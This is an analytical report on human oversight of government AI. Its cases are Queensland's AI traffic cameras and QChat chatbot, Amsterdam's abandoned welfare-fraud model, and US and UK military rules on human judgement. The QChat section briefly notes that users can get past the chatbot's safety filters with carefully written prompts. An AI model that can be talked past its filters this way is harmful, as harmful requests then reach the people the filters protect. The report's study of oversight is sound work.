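Experiments on human review put people in artificial settings. An agency that uses an AI system can study its own reviewers on real cases, but few agencies publish the results. Queensland is a partial exception. Its roadside cameras photograph passing drivers, AI picks out those who may be holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt, and people check the pictures before the state fines anyone. *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the state's independent auditor, the Queensland Audit Office, gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024.

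### From the camera to the fine

The cameras take several pictures of every passing vehicle, including its number plate and front seats. Software inside the camera then looks for a possible offence. According to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), written by the consultancy IIS Partners, the system sends flagged images to the camera supplier and deletes the rest. A supplier employee checks each flagged image, cropped to hide details that could identify people. If the employee sees no offence, the supplier deletes that image too.

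The remaining cases go to the Queensland Revenue Office, which administers the fines. One officer decides whether the picture shows an offence, and a second checks that decision. The law requires an authorised officer to make this decision before the state issues a notice. The recipient gets copies of the images and can pay, name another driver, ask for a review or go to court. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads now lists a fine of A$1,295 and four demerit points for each offence.

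| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | |
| Cases the vendor's staff reviewed | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Potential offences the revenue office reviewed | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines | 114,000 | 83% |

The units change from row to row. The AI can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt, so the number of assessments is not the number of drivers. The fines include some that the state later withdrew. It is also easy to leave out a stage. WhichCar's *Major concern revealed after AI cameras see 114,000 drivers fined*, an article on an Australian motoring site, gave 137,000 as the number of cases people had reviewed, leaving out the 2.7 million that the vendor's staff had already looked at.

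The AI reduced the number of assessments that people had to check by 98.7%. The vendor's staff then rejected about 95% of those it flagged. Because the AI filters assessments for people to review, this rejection rate is less serious than it would be if the AI issued fines by itself. The auditors explained that the high number of reviews lets people check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves.

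The revenue office's figures are more informative about human review, because its cases have already passed both the AI and a person. About 23,000 of them, or one in six, did not lead to a fine, so the officers were not approving everything. But we can't treat all 23,000 as mistakes by the vendor's staff, because an officer may reject a case for another reason, such as a registered medical exemption, and some late December cases may have led to fines in January.

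### A policy that arrived after the cameras

The cameras came into use in July 2021, and the state began issuing fines that November after a period of warning letters. Queensland's AI governance policy dates only from September 2024. It requires agencies to assess the ethical risks of each AI system they use, and the state provides a form for this, the Foundational Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment.

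A year later the transport department had not completed a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras. It had relied mainly on privacy assessments, which covered some of the same subjects, including discrimination and accountability. There was no AI policy for the department to follow when it launched the cameras. The delay was also partly excusable because the state's guidance did not explain whether agencies should apply the form to existing systems.

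The transport minister, Brent Mickelberg, said the existing arrangements were "well-positioned to manage ethical risks", WhichCar reported. The auditors had used nearly the same words but added that the department still needed to check whether the arrangements were effective. The department accepted the recommendations and promised to assess both the cameras and the staff chatbot by 31 December 2025.

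Anyone following this up should ask for the two completed forms and the dates on them. A parliamentary committee questioned the auditors at a briefing in October 2025, and the auditor-general, Rachel Vagg, suggested it might also want to hear from the agencies about their progress. In April 2026, the Queensland Parliament's page *Consideration of Auditor-General Report 2* listed that one briefing and no committee report.

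The missing assessment did not slow the programme down. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reported that the department signed a A$27.4 million contract extension with the vendor, Acusensus, in December 2024, three months after the policy began, and was adding more cameras. In August 2026, Acusensus announced in *Continuing Our Collaborative Work in Queensland to Change Behaviours and Save Lives* (2026) that the work would continue, and said the state had avoided around 15 deaths of unbelted people in each of the last two years. That is a before-and-after comparison by the seller, so it can't separate the cameras' effect from other changes, but it helps explain why the department would not want to switch them off because of a missing assessment.

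### QChat, the staff chatbot

The auditors also examined QChat, a chatbot that the Queensland Government built for its employees to draft, summarise and review text. Between February 2024 and June 2025, staff across the government held 383,000 conversations with it, including 72,000 in the transport department.

The employee who asks for an answer is its only human reviewer, whereas a camera image also has a second reviewer whose job is to check it. Filters from Microsoft and the state's digital department block harmful requests, though the auditors noted that users can get around such filters with carefully written prompts. Such filters would also do little about a summary that leaves out something important.

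The transport department had a dashboard that showed how its staff used QChat, but did not use it to monitor them. It had given QChat no instructions of its own, such as up-to-date departmental information, which would have made outdated answers less likely. Few staff had taken the training. The digital department logged data on unsafe content but had not shared it with the agencies using the tool.

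The department was much better placed to measure human review of the cameras' AI than of QChat. It checked every week whether the AI's results agreed with human assessments, and it reviewed performance figures with the vendor every quarter. QChat had a dashboard of conversation types, which can't be used to calculate an override rate (the share of AI outputs that reviewers change). To calculate one, the department would have to compare a sample of drafts with the letters that staff eventually sent. It promised monitoring procedures by the end of 2025.

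### The offences that no reviewer sees

The reviewers can catch a false accusation but not a missed offence. If the AI misses a driver holding a phone low in their lap, for example, the camera deletes the picture, so no reviewer sees it.

The published figures cannot show how often this happens. If all 114,000 fines were correct and reviewers rejected no real offences, an AI that flagged 90% of the offences the cameras photographed would have missed about 12,700, and one that flagged only half would have missed 114,000. The table above would look the same in both cases.

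The deletion makes sense because nearly all the pictures show people who did nothing wrong, and the state has no reason to keep them. But it also affects how the AI improves. The reviewers' yes-or-no answers help to train the AI, according to an earlier privacy assessment from the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads (2022). Those answers can teach the AI about its false alarms, but not about offences it never flagged.

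The weekly checks could fill this gap only if they included unflagged pictures. In the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), an audit office director told MPs that the checks were a way to see whether the AI identifies potential infringements accurately, but did not say which pictures they cover.

Looking for missed offences in a random sample of unflagged assessments would take a lot of work. Even if the AI missed as many offences as it caught, only about one in 1,800 would contain an offence, so a sample of 10,000 would include five or six. It would probably be cheaper to stage offences on a closed road, with different phones, clothes and lighting, and count how many the AI flags.

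A missed traffic offence lets someone escape a fine, which is generally less serious than fining an innocent person. In other systems, such as the US refugee office's tool for ranking reports about children's safety, a missed case can be more serious than a false alarm.

### Why an override rate proves little

Where reviewers see every output, a little arithmetic shows what they contribute. It needs three quantities:

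- *e*, the share of AI outputs that are wrong
- *d*, the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change

Suppose a system gets a share e of its outputs wrong, and reviewers correct a share d of those errors but also wrongly change a share f of the correct outputs. The override rate is then e·d + (1 − e)·f. The share of outputs still wrong after review is e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f, which is the errors reviewers missed plus the ones they introduced.

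The table shows the results of human review for two different AI systems over 10,000 cases, assuming reviewers catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs.

| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 200 | 40 |
| Correct outputs they spoil | 95 | 99 |
| Total overrides | 295 | 139 |
| Errors after review | 395 | 159 |

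Review makes the worse system's results more accurate but the better system's less accurate, because the better system makes few errors for reviewers to find and produces many correct outputs that they can wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if the AI's error rate, e, is greater than f/(d + f), which for these reviewers is about 2.4%. If a vendor keeps improving the AI, its error rate could fall below that threshold without the agency noticing, since the reviewers would be working exactly as before.

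The override rate alone can't show whether reviewers are correcting errors or adding them. With 500 errors in 10,000 cases, 295 overrides could leave 205 errors if all were right or 795 if all were wrong.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the second column applied to 10,000 drivers flagged by a more accurate camera system, the reviewers would clear 40 innocent drivers and 99 guilty ones. Total errors would rise, but many people would still prefer that result, and it fits a legal system that puts the burden of proof on the state. An agency therefore needs to decide in advance how many wrongly dropped cases it will accept to prevent one wrongful fine.

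### Override rates in Poland and Spain

We can learn more from a very low override rate than from a high one, because reviewers can't have corrected more outputs than they changed. For example, from 2014 Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in about 0.6% of cases. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected at most 6% of the wrong ones. We can't work out from the override rate how many profiles were wrong, so the clerks may have had little to correct, though that is hard to believe of such a crude tool.

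Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The rating affects how much protection she gets. Officers could raise it, but they kept the computer's rating in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms. Unlike Queensland's reviewers, these officers dealt with every case, including those rated low risk, so they had a chance to catch ratings that were too low, the most dangerous kind of mistake. If one rating in five was too low, changing about 5% of ratings would have corrected at most about a quarter of those mistakes.

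Both figures describe systems that are no longer in use. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the rules on the data used for profiling had to be in a statute, and the government abolished the profiling in 2019. Spain still uses computer risk ratings in these cases, but it replaced the system with a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how officers use the current one.

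### Planting known errors

An agency can measure d directly by planting known errors among the reviewers' normal cases. Airport security does something similar when software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. For the Queensland cameras, the test cases could be pictures that the AI wrongly flagged, such as a driver in a black shirt whose black seatbelt is hard to see. A panel of experienced officers would agree on the right answers beforehand, and the software would prevent any test case from becoming a fine.

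Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors. The estimate of d is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 50%. That is precise enough to reject a claim that reviewers catch nearly everything, but not to show whether a new training course raised the rate from 40% to 45%. If they catch 160 of 400, the interval narrows to about 35% to 45%.

The agency also has to measure f, by including cases where the AI is known to be right. This takes a larger sample because the rate is low. One wrong change in 100 correct cases gives an interval from about 0.2% to 5.4%. Reviewers who catch 40% of errors would improve almost any system if f were 0.2%, but if it were 5.4% they would help only where the AI was wrong in at least about 12% of cases. Ten wrong changes in 1,000 correct cases would give a much more useful interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

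The planted cases have to resemble the AI's real errors and be few enough that reviewers don't start to expect them. Absurd mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. Staff may also resent the test if it feels like a trap. It is fairer to tell them that some cases are tests, without saying which, and to use the first results to improve the work rather than to discipline people.

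In 2022 the consultants recommended that the department analyse the accuracy of the second officer's decisions over time. Their 2024 assessment recorded this as "not fully addressed" because the revenue office had quality checks but nobody had done the long-term analysis. The one-in-six rejection rate therefore shows that officers disagreed with the vendor's staff fairly often, but not how often the officers were right.

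### Time, agreement and appeals

Other measures take less work than planting errors because most case-handling software already records the data. The simplest is the time reviewers spend on each case. The vendor's 2.7 million reviews in 2024 come to about 7,400 a day. At ten seconds each, they would take 7,500 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs. Ten seconds may be enough for a clear picture of two hands on a steering wheel. It would be more worrying if reviewers spent no longer on blurred pictures, so an auditor should compare the times for easy and hard cases instead of relying on the average. The 2024 privacy assessment noted that staff in the revenue office's camera unit open hundreds of incidents a week, but gave no time per case.

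Agreement between reviewers is another measure, provided that neither knows what the other decided, since a second officer who sees the first one's answer may go along with it. The raw percentage can also mislead when one answer is much more common. If two reviewers each rejected 95% of the flagged pictures at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by comparing the actual agreement with what chance would produce. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since they may all have learned the same mistake.

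Appeals bring in new information from the person affected, but their results are hard to interpret. Western Australia, which introduced similar cameras, issued 53,890 seatbelt fines between 8 October 2025 and 17 April 2026, according to WhichCar. Drivers asked for a review of 3,381, and the authorities cancelled 2,043, which is 60% of the challenged fines but under 4% of all fines. A later count reported by WhichCar put the totals at more than 81,000 fines issued and about 5,700 cancelled, or 7%.

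The 60% figure probably overstates the error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The 4% figure could be too low, because some innocent people pay the fine to avoid the trouble, or too high, because not every cancellation means a reviewer misread a picture. Some of the cancelled cases involved several fines for one driver. Police dropped hundreds of others because they had trouble proving that drivers knew their passengers weren't properly belted.

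A reviewer can also read the picture correctly and still approve an unfair fine. James Lister, who chaired the Queensland committee's hearing, described constituents who were exempt from wearing a seatbelt for medical reasons. They carried a doctor's letter, which police officers at the roadside had always accepted. After the cameras arrived, they got fines and learned that the state now wanted a different form. The AI and every reviewer could have been right that the driver had no seatbelt on, so neither planted errors nor agreement rates would reveal the problem. A count of appeals by reason would reveal it, if the agency kept one. For Queensland, the useful figure would be the number of 2024's 114,000 fines that the state later withdrew, broken down by reason.

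## Testing before launch and deciding to stop: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, before deciding whether to adopt it. The city dropped the model in November 2023 because it could not rule out discrimination. Queensland's cameras, by contrast, had been issuing fines for nearly three years before the state had an AI policy.

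The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which describes a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, so small differences between the figures mean little.

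### Why the city wanted it

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

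Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first look. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a higher share of them. It projected that each year the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

The design work began in 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal became public. In 2020 a Dutch court halted SyRI, a national system for detecting benefit fraud. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk. Officials therefore knew that another biased model would cause an outcry.

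### The safeguards, and the advice to stop

The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution for each characteristic and adds them up, so an official can see what raised an applicant's score. The final version used 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity.

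The city also assessed the model's effects on data protection and human rights. It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of whom approved. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three steps carried out by people after the model flags an application. One enforcement officer checks whether the application deserves investigation, another investigates, and an official from a different department decides. Staff were to be trained to guard against automation bias.

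In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare clients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected to the use of year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

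On the council's advice, the city removed age and some other variables from the model, but it rejected the council's main recommendation and carried on with the project.

### The first bias test and the repair

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. In May 2022 analysts ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

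"Wrongly flag" can mean several things, and the choice matters. Lighthouse Reports published these rates for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
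| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. No model that makes wrongful flags can equalise all four measures if a larger share of one group's applications deserves investigation. In this data, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were labelled as deserving investigation, though past investigators' prejudices may have influenced the labels.

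The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. They were biased too, but in the other direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among cases that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the connection the model had learned between problems and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants.

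After the repair, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team corrected only for nationality, so the bias against men remained. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap on the last measure in the table.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The city says it started in April, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

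According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the old process and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a comparison the city had not made.

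The city's own summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because they worked from the totals for each group, whereas the summary gives no figures. Neither account rests on a clean comparison. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, which left the city without a current benchmark, but the longer article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

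### How a model passes on past data and fails in use

The share of a group's applicants whom a model wrongly flags depends on what proportion of them have nothing wrong with their applications and how likely the model is to flag such an applicant. A fairness test on past data can find equal shares for two groups even when both of these factors differ between them. If the mix of applicants later changes, the shares can become unequal even if the model stays the same.

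Suppose the repair had cut the chance of flagging a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong from the original model's 43.9% to 34%, and had left the rate for Dutch applicants unchanged. Suppose also that in live use 900 of every 1,000 applicants in each group have nothing wrong, since ordinary applicants are much less likely to have something wrong than people caseworkers have already picked out.

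| Per 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Past data: applicants with nothing wrong | 530 | 403 |
| Chance that the model flags such a person | 25.9% | 34.0% |
| Past data: wrongful flags | 137 | 137 |
| Live use: applicants with nothing wrong (assumed) | 900 | 900 |
| Live use: wrongful flags | 233 | 306 |

The model passes the test on past data exactly, then wrongly flags 31% more non-Dutch than Dutch applicants. The total also rises for both groups. A similar effect probably explains why Amsterdam's model flagged too many people. More than half of its training cases deserved investigation, whereas the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

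The reversed bias is harder to explain because the gap in this example disadvantages non-Dutch applicants, while the gap in Amsterdam disadvantaged Dutch applicants. The correction for nationality may have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023.

Chance may also have played a part. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the numbers would be 244 and 200, and an unbiased model would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. So the journalists could be right that the pilot showed bias, and the city could also be right that the analysis could not settle the matter.

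At the lower of those rates, a pilot would need about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, four times as many applicants as Amsterdam had. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications at the same pace. The request made statistical sense, but the city would have had to keep exposing welfare applicants to a model that might be discriminating against them.

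### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city said it did so because it could not be certain of meeting its condition on preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April.

Amsterdam's decision to stop qualifies as a case in which a commitment constrained a deployment. The city had worked on the model for years, and the team wanted to continue. The stated reason for stopping was a test result. Money was not an obvious motive, because the city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which is less than a quarter of what it hoped to save in one year.

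Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI, recommended ending the project in early November. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes mounting political pressure. Both probably made it easier for the city to act on the test and harder to excuse a bad result.

Five features of the project seem to have helped, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Feature | What the record supports | What is inference |
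|---|---|---|
| Criteria set beforehand | The pilot's goals included less bias and fewer false positives, and the city cited its condition on discrimination when it stopped | That the goals forced the decision; they were directions of improvement, with no maximum gap |
| Comparison with caseworkers | The city measured caseworkers' errors before the pilot | That the comparison affected the decision, which the city justified by the risk of discrimination |
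| Time limit | The city planned the pilot for a few months, and the council chose not to extend it | That a permanent system would have survived the same results |
| Published results | A council committee received the evaluation in February 2024, and the journalists received code and totals | That the prospect of publication encouraged the city to stop, since both the evaluation's release and the article came later |
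| Political ownership | Groot Wassink took the decision and said other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing | That a manager without a political career at stake would have carried on |

The time limit deserves more credit than it usually gets, because a pilot with a fixed end date continues only if someone decides to extend it. The US exemption for pilots, by contrast, sets no maximum length. Political ownership is the best-supported factor, because Groot Wassink publicly explained the decision to stop and the project's manager disagreed with it.

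Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local audit office dated 10 October, promised that high-risk algorithms would go to the city executive for approval. The executive also accepted the auditors' advice to discuss with the council how much certainty the city should seek when ruling out bias. The letter does not mention Smart Check, but it suggests that the city had not yet settled this standard when it stopped the model a few weeks later. A test can never prove that a gap between groups is zero, so requiring certainty would stop any model. A better stopping rule would fix the measure, the groups, the largest acceptable gap and the number of applicants before the pilot starts, and name the person who decides.

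Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register includes little of this. It lists the model as "out of use", with an end date of September 2023. But the text, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics, as the city believed before the pilot.

### Three ways to read the outcome

Some of the people involved thought the safeguards had worked, and they were largely right. De Koning admired the city's willingness to find out whether the model worked instead of insisting that it must. The city found a fault while using the model on a limited number of people, and stopped before it could score every future applicant. Some of the nearly 1,600 applicants may have been investigated needlessly. But earlier tests, which had no consequences for applicants, had missed the problem, and it is hard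 to see how the city could have found it without some live use.

The Participation Council and de Zwart think the project should never have begun. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said it had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk that the system would discriminate. De Zwart argued that removing bias between two nationalities would not protect, for example, migrant women or migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The deeper objection is that the model judges people by patterns in other people's past behaviour, which no reweighting can change. De Zwart would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

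The city might have heeded this objection earlier if elected politicians had discussed it. Council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" and suggested that the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. Better procedures might not have persuaded welfare clients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

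Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that by stopping, the city returned to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than people. The city executive had made a similar point in its October letter, that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

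Berkers is right that stopping the model did not make the process fair, but that does not mean the city should have kept it. The pilot gave no good evidence that the model was fairer than the caseworkers or better at the job. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

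## Commitments to human judgment in defence

Amsterdam let journalists test its fraud model, but armed forces and intelligence agencies rarely allow anything similar. Most civilian rules on government AI also leave them out. M-25-21 and Canada's directive exclude national security systems, and the EU's AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The law of war still applies to every weapon. The other limits on military AI are mainly rules that governments write for their own forces and can change without a vote.

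In the US, the president sets the general direction. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, replaced the previous administration's memorandum and told agencies to adopt AI faster. It also gave officials 90 days to issue a classified annex and to write a policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate".

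### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The Pentagon's main rule on human judgment is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services to design weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. The services may build autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

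Suppose a commander launches a drone to destroy any howitzer of a certain model that it finds in a ten-kilometre square during the next hour. The drone is autonomous because it chooses its own targets. The commander has still exercised judgment about the place, the time and the type of target, and officials have to decide whether that is enough human judgment. If an operator had instead selected a particular column of vehicles for the drone to attack, the drone would be semi-autonomous, even if it found its own way there and chose when to strike.

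The vagueness has a practical reason. One fixed standard would not suit both a gun that has seconds to defend a ship against missiles and a planned strike on a building, which may allow hours of checking. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called the phrase a centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks and noted that the 2023 revision left it unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw that as a missed opportunity to remove an ambiguity. The vagueness also means that an outsider could hardly ever prove that the Pentagon had broken this rule.

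Other duties in the directive are easier to check. The services must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool them. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the directive aims to reduce unintended attacks only to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it gives no figure for those levels.

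It also leaves out cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. Software that analyses surveillance data and proposes targets may therefore fall outside it if officials treat the software as separate from the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from another Washington think tank, argues that such software should count as a weapon system in its own right.

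### The senior review and the ways around it

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development and before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. At the second stage they need test results instead of plans. If they refuse, the services may not develop or field the weapon.

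Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
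- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming it

The defensive exceptions are fairly narrow, but the semi-autonomous exception is wider than it looks. Software may find, track and rank potential targets as long as the operator keeps control of the choice. An operator who approves each suggestion within seconds might meet that condition, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt how much such approval adds.

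In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in it. The duty to design for human judgment still applies, but the waiver removes the check on whether anyone has met it. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and doesn't require anyone to report them. M-25-21, which covers civilian agencies, has stricter waiver rules on both points.

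It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the directive began, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Either no proposal had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked again after the revision, the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. As with the civilian committees, a lack of refusals doesn't prove that the review is weak.

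### Whether the directive has changed

The 2023 directive appears to be still in force. Trump's NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update it and required a review every year after that, but three months after the deadline there was no public report of a new version. The *DoW Issuances* list on the Pentagon's website gives the date of each directive and its latest change, so anyone can check whether the update has been issued. (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

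In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on how US forces choose targets, but didn't publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text. Its story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a chapter on the future that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would mean moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This assurance is stronger than the directive, which permits weapons that select and strike targets by themselves. The official's statement may accurately describe current practice, but it isn't binding.

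The pressure for speed is also growing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In September Hegseth also told the services to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. A fast review of a defensive weapon can be reasonable, since delay may also lead to deaths. But if refusing takes more paperwork than approving, officials will probably refuse less often.

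### What became of the responsible AI programme

The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy, so the review is partly only as good as the programme behind them. GAO reported on that programme in October 2026. It surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, out of more than 300 projects in the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, gives the main results:

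- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six responsible AI tenets, which date from 2021.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after its launch.

Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. It is also unclear from ten answers how common these problems are among the other projects. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but in February 2026 only three were filled, and it was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo and not a department instruction.

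The Pentagon agreed to clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees responsible AI and to address the understaffing, but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had set a different priority in January, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The programme still exists, but its three staff can't advise on hundreds of projects in any depth.

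### The UK's rules on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), its rule on "dependable" AI, in November 2024. JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including office systems, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. It implements a 2022 policy that requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The word "appropriate" gives British officials much the same freedom as it gives American ones. JSP 936 binds the ministry's own staff, but it isn't a statute, and a citizen can't sue simply because an official ignored it.

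The UK does better on public reporting. The Ministry of Defence has Responsible AI Senior Officers, who are meant to oversee how its organisations apply the policy. Their report, *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025), covers the ministry's approach and its progress since 2024. It is the ministry's account of its own work, so it can't replace an audit. But when the next report appears, members of Parliament can compare the two and ask about any promise that has disappeared.

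### The Anthropic dispute: can a supplier set the limits?

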